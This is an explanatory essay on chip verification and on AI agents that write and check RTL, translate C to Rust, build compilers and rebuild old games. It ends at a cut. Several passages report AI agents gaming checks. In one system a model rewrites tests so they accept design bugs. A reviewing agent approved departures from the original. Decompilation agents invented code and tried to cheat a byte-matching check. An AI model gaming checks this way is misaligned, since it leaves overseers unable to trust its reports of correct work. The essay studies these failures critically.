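To find errors in the RTL itself, a team can write an independent reference model, run the same tests on both and compare the results. A reference model of a processor executes instructions one at a time and calculates what the registers and memory should contain. It doesn't have to be fast or fit on a chip, so it can be much simpler than the RTL. A reference model for the Pentium's divider could have used ordinary long division, which needs no SRT table. Nicely's older computers happened to serve as a reference model for the Pentium.

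The comparison can't catch a mistake that both versions share. If one engineer writes both, a misunderstanding can end up in both. Even two engineers who work separately may read an ambiguous sentence the same way and both let the 4-bit adder wrap around. If one chooses wrapping and the other saturation, the team at least learns from the disagreement that it has to ask the customer.

The RTL also makes it hard to see what designers meant, because it contains so much detail about how the circuit works. IBM admitted in 2000 that hardware descriptions failed to capture designers' real intent, as part of an argument for writing more abstract models. Darringer and colleagues expected such models to help with choosing tests, measuring what the tests covered, and formal proofs.

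### Assertions and empty proofs

An assertion is one formal statement about a design's behaviour, and writing one takes less work than writing a full reference model. For example, a chip may contain a queue with a signal that shows when the queue is full. An engineer writing an assertion for that signal has to state that it is 1 when every slot is in use and 0 otherwise, not just that it is "correct". Jain, Rawat and Prajapati give this advice with a similar example in *GenAI Leap in Formal Verification Testplanning*.

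A simulator can test an assertion during each run, while a model checker can prove it for all runs. The simplest model checkers start with the states the design can be in after a reset. They add every state the design can reach from these in one clock tick with any permitted input, and repeat this until they find no new ones. If the assertion fails in any of these states, the model checker produces a sequence of inputs that leads there. Otherwise the assertion always holds.

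Each extra bit of storage can double the number of states, so model checking works best on parts of a chip. IBM used its model checker, RuleBase, on bus bridges, cache controllers and individual units of processors.

When an assertion fails, either the design or the assertion may be wrong, and an engineer has to find out which. Some tools write assertions automatically from patterns in simulations of the RTL. Jain and colleagues warn that such assertions can repeat the RTL's flaws. If the RTL always drops a carry, a tool may write an assertion that requires the carry to be dropped.

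A proved assertion can also be worthless. Suppose the customer asks for a second output on the 4-bit adder, called `overflow`, which should be 1 whenever the sum is too large. An engineer writes this in SystemVerilog:

```
(A + B > 4'd15) |=> overflow
```

The part before the arrow is the trigger, and the part after it must be true one clock tick later. `4'd15` means the number 15 in four bits. Since A and B are also four bits wide, Verilog computes their sum in four bits and drops the carry, so the sum is never greater than 15. The trigger therefore never occurs, which makes the assertion true of every design, including one where `overflow` is always 0. Engineers call this a vacuous proof. If the engineer had written plain `15`, Verilog would have used at least 32 bits and the assertion would have worked.

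A wrong input constraint can have the same effect. If someone tells the model checker that A and B never exceed 7, even the corrected assertion is vacuous. To guard against this, engineers also have the tool search for a run in which the trigger occurs. If there is none, the proof hasn't tested anything. But even a trigger that occurs may be the wrong one, and a person has to notice that.

### Random tests and coverage

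Because model checking can't handle a whole processor, teams also simulate the complete design. IBM's engineers originally wrote test programs by hand or took pieces of code from earlier machines. By 1990 they were also using programs that generated random tests, biased towards interesting cases. In a later tool, AVPGEN, an engineer wrote a template for a kind of test and left some values open. The tool chose values that satisfied the engineer's constraints, postponing each choice as long as possible so it could steer the test into unusual situations.

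This is constrained random testing. The constraints keep the tests legal, and they can also strongly affect what the tests find. IBM's simulator ran a model of its PowerPC 601 processor at about 350 clock cycles per second on one workstation. At that speed, nine billion random divisions would take about 26 years if each took 32 cycles, which is enough for 64 bits at two bits per cycle. But Gwennap reports an estimate by the engineer Tim Coe that divisors just below 3, such as 2.9999995, triggered the Pentium bug about once in 200,000 divisions, which would take about five hours to simulate at the same speed. Rounding errors in an ordinary calculation like 4.1 − 1.1 can produce such divisors.

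Of course, Coe made his estimate after the bug was known. Beforehand, a team has to decide which situations are worth testing and then find out whether its tests have reached them. In coverage-driven verification, engineers list those situations and count how often each one occurs. They then adjust the constraints, or write a test by hand, for any that are missing. For the 4-bit adder, the results of 100 random tests might look like this:

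| Situation | Share of all 256 input pairs | Times reached | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum fits into four bits | 136 | 55 | Nothing |
| The sum is too large | 120 | 45 | Nothing |
| The sum is exactly 15 | 16 | 6 | Nothing |
| The sum is exactly 16 | 15 | 7 | Nothing |
| Both inputs are 15 | 1 | 0 | Add a test by hand |

After one more test, coverage is 100 percent, which means every listed situation has occurred. But the adder may have handled some of them incorrectly. To check that, the team still needs assertions or a reference model. If the reference model wraps around, a wrapping adder will pass with full coverage, even if the customer wanted a saturating one.

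The list also depends on what the people who write it believe can happen. A team testing the Pentium's divider might reasonably have tried to reach every table cell that was supposed to be in use. But the designers had wrongly treated the five faulty cells as unused, so the tests could have reached full coverage without reading them.

All this testing takes a lot of computing. IBM could simulate about a billion clock cycles of a large multiprocessor system over a weekend by running tests on many workstations at once. A 1 GHz processor runs that many in one second. At Intel, according to Gelsinger and colleagues, simulating RTL still takes more than 80 percent of the computing resources. Equivalence checking became a routine step there, but formal methods didn't replace simulation as the main way to find errors in the RTL.

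### How often chips still fail

The 3081 was IBM's first machine to rely on simulation to check its logic. Engineers found 84 percent of its logic design problems before they built the hardware. By 2000, IBM's standard was above 96 percent, according to Darringer and colleagues. These are IBM's own figures, and they include only problems that someone eventually found.

The best-known figures for the wider industry come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, runs with Wilson Research Group. It measures first-silicon success, meaning the first version of a chip back from the factory is good enough for production. Otherwise the team needs a respin, a corrected version with new masks. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents who worked on chips with fixed circuits reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 percent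 in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA says the rate had historically been around 30 percent and had already fallen to 24 percent in the survey before the 2024 one.

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Only 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on such chips, so 5 percent is about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns that since 2024 the survey has recruited people through a sample provider instead of industry lists. That would make the drop from 14.4 to 5 percent easier to interpret than the longer decline from 30, but Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a sample drawn from industry lists.

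Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins in the 2026 survey, which also lists firmware, security, safety, power and timing. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that logic and functional errors ranked first in the 2022 survey, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Design mistakes were the leading cause of the functional errors, but changed and incorrect specifications also contributed. Siemens EDA adds that verification engineers and project managers often complain about incomplete specifications. An equivalence checker finds no mismatch when the RTL faithfully follows a wrong specification.

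Companies have responded by hiring more verification engineers. According to SemiWiki, their number in the survey grew by 144 percent between 2014 and 2022, while the number of design engineers grew by 50 percent. By 2022 a typical project had as many verification engineers as design engineers. The design engineers also said they spent about half their time on verification. On a project with equal numbers of each, verification would take up about three quarters of the engineers' combined time.

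Even so, a chip can pass every check and fail in use. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products in which each block is correct, coverage is complete and the formal properties pass, but the parts don't work together under real conditions. Different teams may have checked the hardware, the firmware and the power management separately, each relying on assumptions about the others. Engineers discover some of those assumptions only when they switch on the first chip, because nobody had written them down.

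## What do engineers still do when AI agents write the hardware description?

Writing and verifying RTL takes most of the engineering hours on a chip. In 2026 the three leading suppliers of design tools, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all introduced AI agents meant to do much of that work. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) survey the research behind such agents in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* and describe a future stage where "AI drives flow, Human defines intent". People would still write the top description, but in English, and an AI model would translate it into RTL. When the survey came out in December 2025, no such agent had taken an industrial-grade chip all the way to the factory without human help.

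### The agents on sale

Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents "all answer to older tools". They run the simulators and proof tools that engineers already use, read the results and decide what to try next, but they don't replace those tools.

In *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems*, Synopsys describes dividing the work among several agents. One interprets the specification, writes the RTL, plans and builds the tests, and works out why they fail. Another handles the floorplan, placement, routing and timing. In July, Synopsys (2026) claimed that its verification agent reached validated RTL up to 50 times as fast as "traditional verification workflows" without its agents, with 20 percent more coverage. That baseline could describe almost any process. In March, Synopsys (2026) had made a more modest claim about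 an earlier workflow, saying it was doubling customers' productivity and in some cases raising it fivefold. In an analyst's report, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026) is still waiting for named customers and audited baselines to support the 50-fold figure.

Cadence's ChipStack does similar work. It tests designs with the company's simulator, Xcelium, and its formal verification tool, Jasper, and corrects bugs in the RTL. It passes "critical design decisions" to an engineer, and people give the final approval. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) says that testing and verification can run more than 40 times as fast, again the vendor's own figure.

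Siemens demonstrates its Fuse agent on a narrower job, characterising a library, which means working out how each standard cell behaves at different voltages and temperatures. In *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, the engineer asks the agent to do this and fix any problems itself, adding, "I am going to bed". Siemens reports a speedup of more than 10 times. This is a sensible job to leave overnight because physics determines the right answer and Siemens' tools can calculate it, whereas no tool can calculate what the customer wanted the 4-bit adder to do on overflow.

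Much of this was only just reaching customers in late 2026. Cadence planned early access for the second half of the year. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys' platform was due for general release by the end of the year. Siemens says its agents are already in production. In September, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI under the name GPT-Synopsys.

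### Levels of autonomy

Vendors rank their agents by level of autonomy. *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows* (Krishnamoorthy, 2025) describes the scale that Synopsys uses. At Level 1, an assistant writes scripts and design files for an engineer. At Level 2, agents carry out specific tasks, and at Level 3, several agents coordinate across the workflow. Level 4 agents also judge their results and change the steps, the settings or even the input files to improve them. At Level 5, the engineer "will simply enter the product specification" and get back a whole subsystem.

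Companies rate their chip-design agents by level, which measures how much an agent does without help, not how often it is right. In October 2025 Krishnamoorthy, a Synopsys executive, put the technology at Level 1. Five months later Synopsys demonstrated a workflow that it placed at Level 4. Nenni (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering*, reported from the same event that Level 5 was still early and exploratory, but Cadence claimed Level 5 for ChipStack at the end of May. Zang and colleagues use a different scale, which stops at 4. According to Burke, hardware engineers treat such labels as marketing until someone proves them.

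### From 219 words to a processor

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe one agent's work in unusual detail in *Design Conductor*. Their company, Verkor, gave the agent a 219-word document asking for a simple RISC-V processor. Twelve hours later, it had produced several versions, complete with layout.

| Step | What the agent does | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | Writes a design proposal | **Model:** another instance of the agent reviews it |
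| Write RTL | Writes each block, with tests for it | **Tool:** a simulator, but running the agent's own tests |
| Simulate | Runs programs on the whole processor | **Tool:** comparison with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator |
| Read the failure | Traces a wrong value to its cause | **Model:** the agent's own judgment |
| Repair | Changes the RTL | **Tool:** the comparison with Spike again |
| Synthesise | Produces gates and a layout, then speeds up slow paths | **Tool:** timing analysis |
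| Check equivalence | Compares the gates with the RTL | **Tool:** an equivalence checker |

Verkor's document didn't ask for an equivalence check, but a team would normally run one before paying for masks.

One bug shows how the loop works. A processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so after a jump it has to discard what it fetched. In one test, Spike's third write to a register put the hexadecimal value 3224 in register x2, while the agent's processor put 300c in x5. The agent converted the simulator's record of the signals into a table, used it to trace the program, and found that an instruction just after a jump had run when it should have been discarded. The agent had understood this requirement and included it in its design proposal, but had implemented it wrongly. A reference model such as Spike is good at catching that kind of mistake.

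The reviews by another instance of the agent are harder to assess. In one review of the multiplier, the reviewing instance traced seven scenarios cycle by cycle and approved the design "with minor concerns", although it also listed two major concerns.

Zang and colleagues discuss the objection that relying on a model's guesses in chip design is like "using dice to guide a scalpel". They reply that the model only proposes designs, which conventional tools then accept or reject. A quick inner loop uses compiler messages to remove syntax errors, and a slower outer loop uses simulation or formal proof to find wrong behaviour. This is a good answer as long as the tools have something reliable to compare the design with, as Verkor's agent did with the RISC-V simulator Spike.

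Verkor's people wrote the requirements, chose the reference and stopped the agent after it had used a certain amount of computing. By then its design had reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target they had set. The layout also uses a research model of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could make the chip as it stands.

The division of labour was similar in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). Agents wrote and verified the RTL, while a person set the goals at each stage, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop.

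### The same misreading in every check

Spike was a good reference model because other people had written it, following a published standard. Most new blocks on a chip have no such model. If the agent has to write one too, it works from the same document it used for the RTL, and a single misreading can end up in both.

Suppose an agent reads the customer's sentence about the 4-bit adder and decides that large sums should wrap around. It writes `y <= a + b`. Its reference model adds the two numbers and drops the carry, and its assertion requires Y to equal the lowest four bits of the sum. Its coverage list includes sums too large for four bits, and its tests reach all of them. The simulator finds no mismatch, the model checker proves the assertion, coverage is 100 percent, and the netlist is equivalent to the RTL. But the adder is wrong if the customer wanted large sums to saturate.

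Two engineers might have read the sentence differently and noticed the gap, which is less likely when one model does both jobs.

Some research systems try to keep the checker separate from the designer. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) has a model generate tests from the specification alone, so the tests can't copy a bug from the RTL. They can still repeat a misreading of the specification.

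*PRO-V-R1* (2025) describes a riskier approach. When a test fails, a model judges whether the fault lies in the design or in the test, and the system can revise the test until it agrees with the design. Generated tests do contain mistakes, so something has to make this judgment. But if the model mistakes a design bug for a test error, the system will rewrite a good test to accept the bug.

*BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having two engineers. When the system creates new training tasks, one instance of a model writes a specification and a reference model. A second instance is given only the specification and public documentation of the interface, and writes its own reference model. A third compares the two reference models and requests repairs if necessary. A difference between them may reveal that the specification is ambiguous. But all three are instances of the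 same model, so they may well fill a gap in the specification in the same way.

Formal tools don't solve this either. Zang and colleagues describe systems that use proof tools to check that AI-written assertions are mathematically consistent, but an assertion that the adder must wrap around can be consistent even if the designers wanted something else. Companies mostly advertise the time saved. Synopsys (2025) says that automatically setting up formal tests made engineers at one unnamed customer 35 percent more productive, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the assertions expressed what the designers wanted.

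### How well agents design and test

Agents now score almost perfectly on small RTL exercises. Zang and colleagues give a pass rate of about 63 percent for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on VerilogEval, a widely used set of such exercises. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues reported 99.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra on an extended version, where the model could test and revise its work before submitting it. Terra also scored 98.0 percent on RTLLM and 95.7 percent on part of CVDP, two other established sets.

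Wu and colleagues then wrote 60 harder tasks in areas such as cryptography and signal processing. Terra's RTL was correct on 85.0 percent of them and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's on 88.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 92.9 percent on VerilogEval to 36.7 percent on the new tasks, so a high score on the older exercises can be misleading. Zang and colleagues compare such exercises to judging an aircraft engineer by their paper planes. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) also describes existing sets as too small and narrow for current agents, and offers more than 17,000 cases.

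Models fail partly because they misread specifications. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) distinguishes these errors from those caused by a lack of RTL knowledge. Larger models and training on RTL reduced the knowledge errors, but misreadings remained the main obstacle. Terra's scores suggest that models have since improved on both kinds of error.

In their tests, Wu and colleagues have the agent write a reference model as well as the RTL, and they check each separately against a hidden reference. Terra's reference models were right on 90.0 percent of the new tasks. The hidden reference can expose a misreading shared by the agent's RTL and its reference model, but a company designing something new has no such reference.

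Testing a design properly is much harder for agents than writing a small one. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a complete testbench, the software that feeds inputs to a design and checks its outputs, for each of 95 specifications. The researchers ran each testbench on a correct design and on ten copies with one planted bug each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex agent, got the best results.

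| Requirement | Tasks on which the best agent met it, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Its reference model makes no wrong predictions | 67 |
| It catches all ten planted bugs | 53 |
| It reaches 90 percent on four measures of coverage | 35 |
| All of the above | 20 |

Twenty out of 95, or 21 percent, is a harsh score for an agent that caught 86 percent of the planted bugs on average and took about 16 minutes per task. But the coverage requirement is achievable, since Qian and colleagues included a task only if human experts had reached 90 percent coverage on it. The agents also had an advantage that a real team lacks, because they could run their testbenches on the correct design while they worked, though they couldn't read it. On a real project, the design used to try out testbenches may itself contain bugs.

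Of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 had a reference model that was wrong on inputs the agent hadn't chosen to test. Qian and colleagues warn that a "shared simplification" can make an agent's tests and reference model agree with each other without following the specification. The adder example showed the same danger, but here it was measured on real hardware designs, and the agent wrote only the testbench.

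The researchers also examined 50 of this agent's failures from an earlier round. They attributed 35 to insufficient testing, 13 to the reference model and two to simulations that took too long. One design had to recognise network packets whose type field was 0800 in hexadecimal. The agent tried various wrong types, but none that differed from 0800 only in the last bit, so its tests couldn't catch a filter that ignored that bit. When testing a queue, the agent never changed the input while the clock was high, so it missed a bug that let data through then. In *Agentic AI for Chip Design Verification*, Marosok, Halm and colleagues also name reasoning about time as a weakness, and say that AI models fall short on the "last mile" of coverage.

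### What engineers still find hard to hand over

In Electronics For You's *Three Chip Verification Tasks Still Challenge AI Agents*, Vikash Kumar, a senior verification architect at the processor designer Arm, names three jobs he wouldn't yet leave to agents. One is writing a test plan from a specification that runs to thousands of pages and refers to other specifications. Engineers have to tell the agent which approach to take and which areas to cover, and a gap in the plan can carry over into the tests and the coverage list. *DVBench*'s results partly support him. An AI judge gave the best agent 94 out of 100 for listing what each design should do but only 77 for planning how to test it, and the designs were fairly small.

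Kumar's second example is finding the cause of a failure in a waveform file, which records how signals change during a simulation. Verkor's agent did this for the faulty jump, but the table it made from the file had only 26 rows, while waveform files on large projects can take up gigabytes. Kumar's third example is debugging simulations of the netlist with realistic delays. An equivalence proof doesn't help when a signal merely arrives late, and the agent has to trace the fault through gates instead of readable RTL.

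Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, raises a different problem in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. If someone asks for the "best" chip for AI without defining "best", a model will produce something anyway, and the person will then "play whack-a-mole" with its flaws. Verkor avoided this by telling its agent to maximise the score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The document set no limit on power or area, which was fine for a demonstration, but someone designing a battery-powered sensor would have needed to set such limits.

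Markov does see agents helping with specifications. Engineers sometimes describe a chip's power wiring in ordinary language, and someone then has to formalize the description. He says AI has cut this step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though people still have to check the result.

Krishnamoorthy says in Synopsys' *AI in Engineering* that engineers must change from "chefs" into "good food critics". Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* recommends human review "where mistakes are costly", which describes a lot of the work in chip design.

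### Whether people will keep the top level

Engineers disagree about how long people will need to do this review. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, Thomas Andersen of Synopsys says people will have to stay in control "for quite some time", or companies will build many chips that don't work. Sridhar Boinapally of Intel isn't sure that people will need to check the automated work, since people "make lots of errors" themselves. The fact that few chips work the first time supports his point. Alex Starr of AMD expects full autonomy, with several agents checking what a person would have reviewed, so that nobody depends on a single model.

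Agents have already taken on part of this role. In *DVBench* they wrote the test plans and reference models as well as the tests. Wu and colleagues built a system that also writes specifications. Starting from 60 tasks, it searched for public software that matched its weaknesses and turned that software into 100 new pairs of specifications and reference models. Training a smaller model on these pairs raised its score on the 60 test tasks from 55 to 75 percent, compared with 73.3 percent after training on 540 tasks that people had reviewed. The agent's specifications were therefore good enough to learn from, although it took what each design should compute from existing software.

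Customers often leave that open in their requests, and Starr's group of agents might not notice the gap if they all filled it the same way. Cadence's promise to refer critical decisions to engineers has the same weakness, because the agent must first recognise that it is making a critical decision.

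## When can an agent's task be set by giving it something to match?

A customer who already owns a working 4-bit adder can ask for one that behaves the same but uses less power, without describing addition. If the agent needs to know what should happen on overflow, it can feed the old adder 5 and 12. If the answer is 15, the new adder has to saturate too. The customer may never have thought about overflow, but the old adder gives an output for each of the 256 possible input pairs, and the agent can match those outputs.

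Synthesis tools and compilers have always done tasks of this kind, since their output must match the RTL or the source code. Agents can also do translations for which nobody has written an algorithm, such as turning an old C program into natural-looking code in another language, and a validator can check those translations in the same way.

But an agent that returns the old adder unchanged will pass any equivalence check, so whoever sets the task must also say what should improve and how to measure it.

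The old adder's faults also become part of the goal. If it wraps around and leaves dark spots on a display, the new one has to do the same. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found a translated function that gave the right result where the original gave a wrong one, and counted this as a defect because the original was the standard of comparison. That was correct given the stated goal, but the program's owner would probably have preferred the function that gave the right result.

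### Making existing code faster

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses AI models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the agent builds on those that score well. In 2025 Google gave it the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in its TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and asked for less area and power with the same function. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the result was still correct, and it went into an upcoming chip.

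In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design from the agent as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. If he means the design discussed here, his praise is overstated, because Google's ordinary synthesis tools found the same saving independently.

Google also had AlphaEvolve edit the intermediate code that a compiler had produced for FlashAttention, a routine that accounts for much of the computation in large AI models. The system checked each candidate's output against the original's on random inputs. These tests are quick enough to run on every candidate but can miss rare cases, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. That version ran 32 percent faster than the original.

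Compiler developers can use a proof tool for that last step. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave agents 19 cases in which LLVM had failed to simplify code, and asked them to add the missing rule. In one case, the code shifts 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the last bit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, that bit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler could test whether x equals 2 instead.

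The team tried each agent's rule on many variants of the code. Alive2 checked whether the simplified code was a refinement of the original, and another tool estimated how many processor cycles it would take. None of the four models matched human developers on both counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules were valid as often as the human ones but sped up far fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash's rules helped about as many programs as the human ones but were wrong or harmful somewhat more often. Newer models may well do better. The agents' rules often covered only the reported example. In the shift case, one rule missed similar code starting from 15 instead of 4. An equivalence check can't detect this, because code the compiler leaves unchanged is equivalent to itself.

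Agents also write GPU kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors. The reference is usually a short, slow version in PyTorch, a library that AI researchers use. *LARK* (2026) describes a system in which agents write proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch version, and Lean, a proof assistant, checks them. The paper reports that the system verified nine of ten kernels from popular open-source software for running language models and found a data race in the tenth, a bug where the result depends on which of two threads reaches a memory location first.

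### Translating C into Rust

A C program can mistakenly read or write outside its own data, and attackers exploit this. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most programs that could make this mistake. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, therefore runs a programme, TRACTOR, to automate translating old C code into Rust.

The Rust version shouldn't copy every fault of the original. If a C program reads past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined, so refinement allows the translation to do anything, including stopping with an error, which is the reason for moving to Rust. But a mistake in the program's logic has a defined result, and the translation has to reproduce it.

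Most recent translators use language models and check the result with tests. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a typical setup. A tool runs the original program and the translation on generated inputs, and if it finds no difference before a time limit, the translation counts as a success.

Hassnain surveyed 34 C-to-Rust translators and re-tested the eleven whose developers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. All eleven releases included wrong translations, with 160 separate defects in total, 93 of them outright errors on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the wrong translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the defect. One Rust function was supposed to append only the first letter of "hello" to a text but appended the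 whole word. None of the translator's 14 tests for that library called the function.

A translator called VERT checked its output with tests and a bounded proof tool. A function for hexagonal numbers passed both, although it computed n² instead of n(2n − 1). In the released version, the proof tool never reached the statement that compares the original's result with the translation's, so the proof was vacuous, like the one about the adder's `overflow` output. Fixing that alone might not have exposed the error, because the tool considered only n = 0 and n = 1 for the original, and the two formulas agree on both. They first differ at n = 2, where the right answer is 6 and the translation gives 4.

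Hassnain also measured how well the re-test finds bugs by planting some in correct translations. The re-test caught 20 to 91 percent of them, depending on the translator, so the true number of defects is probably well above 160.

Beyond equivalence, DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Older, rule-based translators already produce Rust that follows the C closely, but much of it uses a mode that switches off some of Rust's protections. An equivalence check can't distinguish such code from good Rust. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the programme, writes in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) that experience suggests "human judgment remains essential".

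### A compiler that has to agree with GCC

Large programs often depend on what a particular compiler does in cases the C standard leaves open. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked AI agents to write a C compiler compatible with GCC. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

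Ordinary test suites worked well at first, because each agent could fix a different failing test. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single test, so all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug didn't affect the selected files. If it failed, the agents could narrow down the cause by moving some of those files back to GCC and testing again. With different selections, the agents could work on different bugs.

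This method checks whether the finished kernel works instead of comparing machine code, which would differ anyway. Passing the check doesn't prove the compiler correct. The new compiler eventually built a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites. Carlini still warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment, because if the check is flawed, "Claude will solve the wrong problem".

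Programs compiled with the new compiler run more slowly than those compiled with GCC with all its optimisations switched off. The new compiler could also produce correct code for an early stage of starting up a PC, but that code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and thought it resembled a "competent textbook implementation". According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner thinks rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI, while design matters more.

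### Rebuilding a game byte for byte

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games use a stricter check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that in matching decompilation, they revise their C code until the game's original compiler, with the original settings, turns it into exactly the bytes that shipped. Matching bytes amount to proof that the new code behaves like the original, and comparing them takes almost no time. An agent can work against such a check for hours without a person grading its attempts.

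*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter from 2009, at first without giving them anything to match. Within a month, four agents had reconstructed about 80 percent of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the source code was very readable. But much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary.

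One of the four agents reviewed the others' work, but it accepted any change that came with a comment justifying it. Heumann attributes this to the goal his team had set, which included bug fixes and a more portable program as well as a faithful copy, so the reviewer could treat a difference from the original as an improvement. The team postponed the improvements and added an automatic check of each function against the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents first tried to cheat this check, but that 99 percent of the functions are now present and 83 percent match byte for byte. Some functions that don't match may still be correct, because different instructions can do the same thing, but comparing bytes can't confirm this.

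This kind of work used to take volunteers years. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, where they tracked their progress, announced that the site would close. The administrator wrote that AI had sped up the work significantly but had "broken" its community aspect (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

Many hobbyists also want more than matching bytes. Willison (2025) reports in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, thinks the source should look like something a developer of that era would have written. That is close to what DARPA asks of Rust, and someone has to read the code to judge whether it meets that standard.

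### Why no tool can settle every case

Comparing bytes works only when the new program should compile to the same file as the original. Otherwise a checker has to compare the programs' behaviour, and no checker can do this for all programs, however much computing power it has.

Program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program P, someone could write one program that just prints 0 and another that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P stops. A tool that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

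Circuits avoid this problem because they have a fixed number of registers, so they have a finite number of states, which a checker could in principle go through one by one. A program can repeat a loop any number of times and keep allocating more memory. Real computers have finite memory, but far too much for a checker to go through every state.

Some tools limit what they check, as Alive2 does for loops, and can miss a bug that appears only beyond the limit. Others restrict the programs they accept. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a translator that requires a formal equivalence check for every program but handles only eBPF programs, which are small pieces of code that run inside the Linux kernel under tight restrictions. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that never approves a wrong GPU kernel and recognises every correct one in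 a defined class.

A person or an AI model can also attempt a full proof, though it may not succeed. A proof by induction covers a loop of any length. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, while Lean checked each attempt. They tried this on 148 changes to LLVM code, half of them wrong, and settled 147. Some of the proofs covered numbers of every width at once, whereas Alive2 has to check each width separately. However, the loops all came from a restricted class.

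### When the new program looks nothing like the old one

A newly written program may share few intermediate values with its reference, which is also what makes two different multipliers hard to compare. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes a C function that looks for duplicates in a set of numbers. It copies the numbers into an array, sorts them, and loops through them by index, comparing each with the one before. The Rust version uses ready-made methods instead of the loop. It also keeps the numbers in a `Vec`, a record containing a pointer to the data, its length and the space reserved, so the two versions look quite different in memory.

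The team relates both layouts to the same abstract list of numbers. The proof starts with the same list on both sides, and each library function, such as sorting, has a description of what it does to that list. If the lists still agree after each step, the proof doesn't have to cover where either language keeps its data.

An AI agent works out the details of the proof for each program, and Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checks them, so nobody has to trust the agent. Kim and colleagues tried this on translations of the 519 C programs in VERT's test suite. They proved 486 translations correct no matter how long the programs run, found three wrong, and left 30 undecided. Each check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The descriptions of the library functions still have to be trusted. The proofs compare each C program with its translation in LLVM's intermediate code, so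 they don't cover the remaining steps to machine code.

### Deciding what counts as the same

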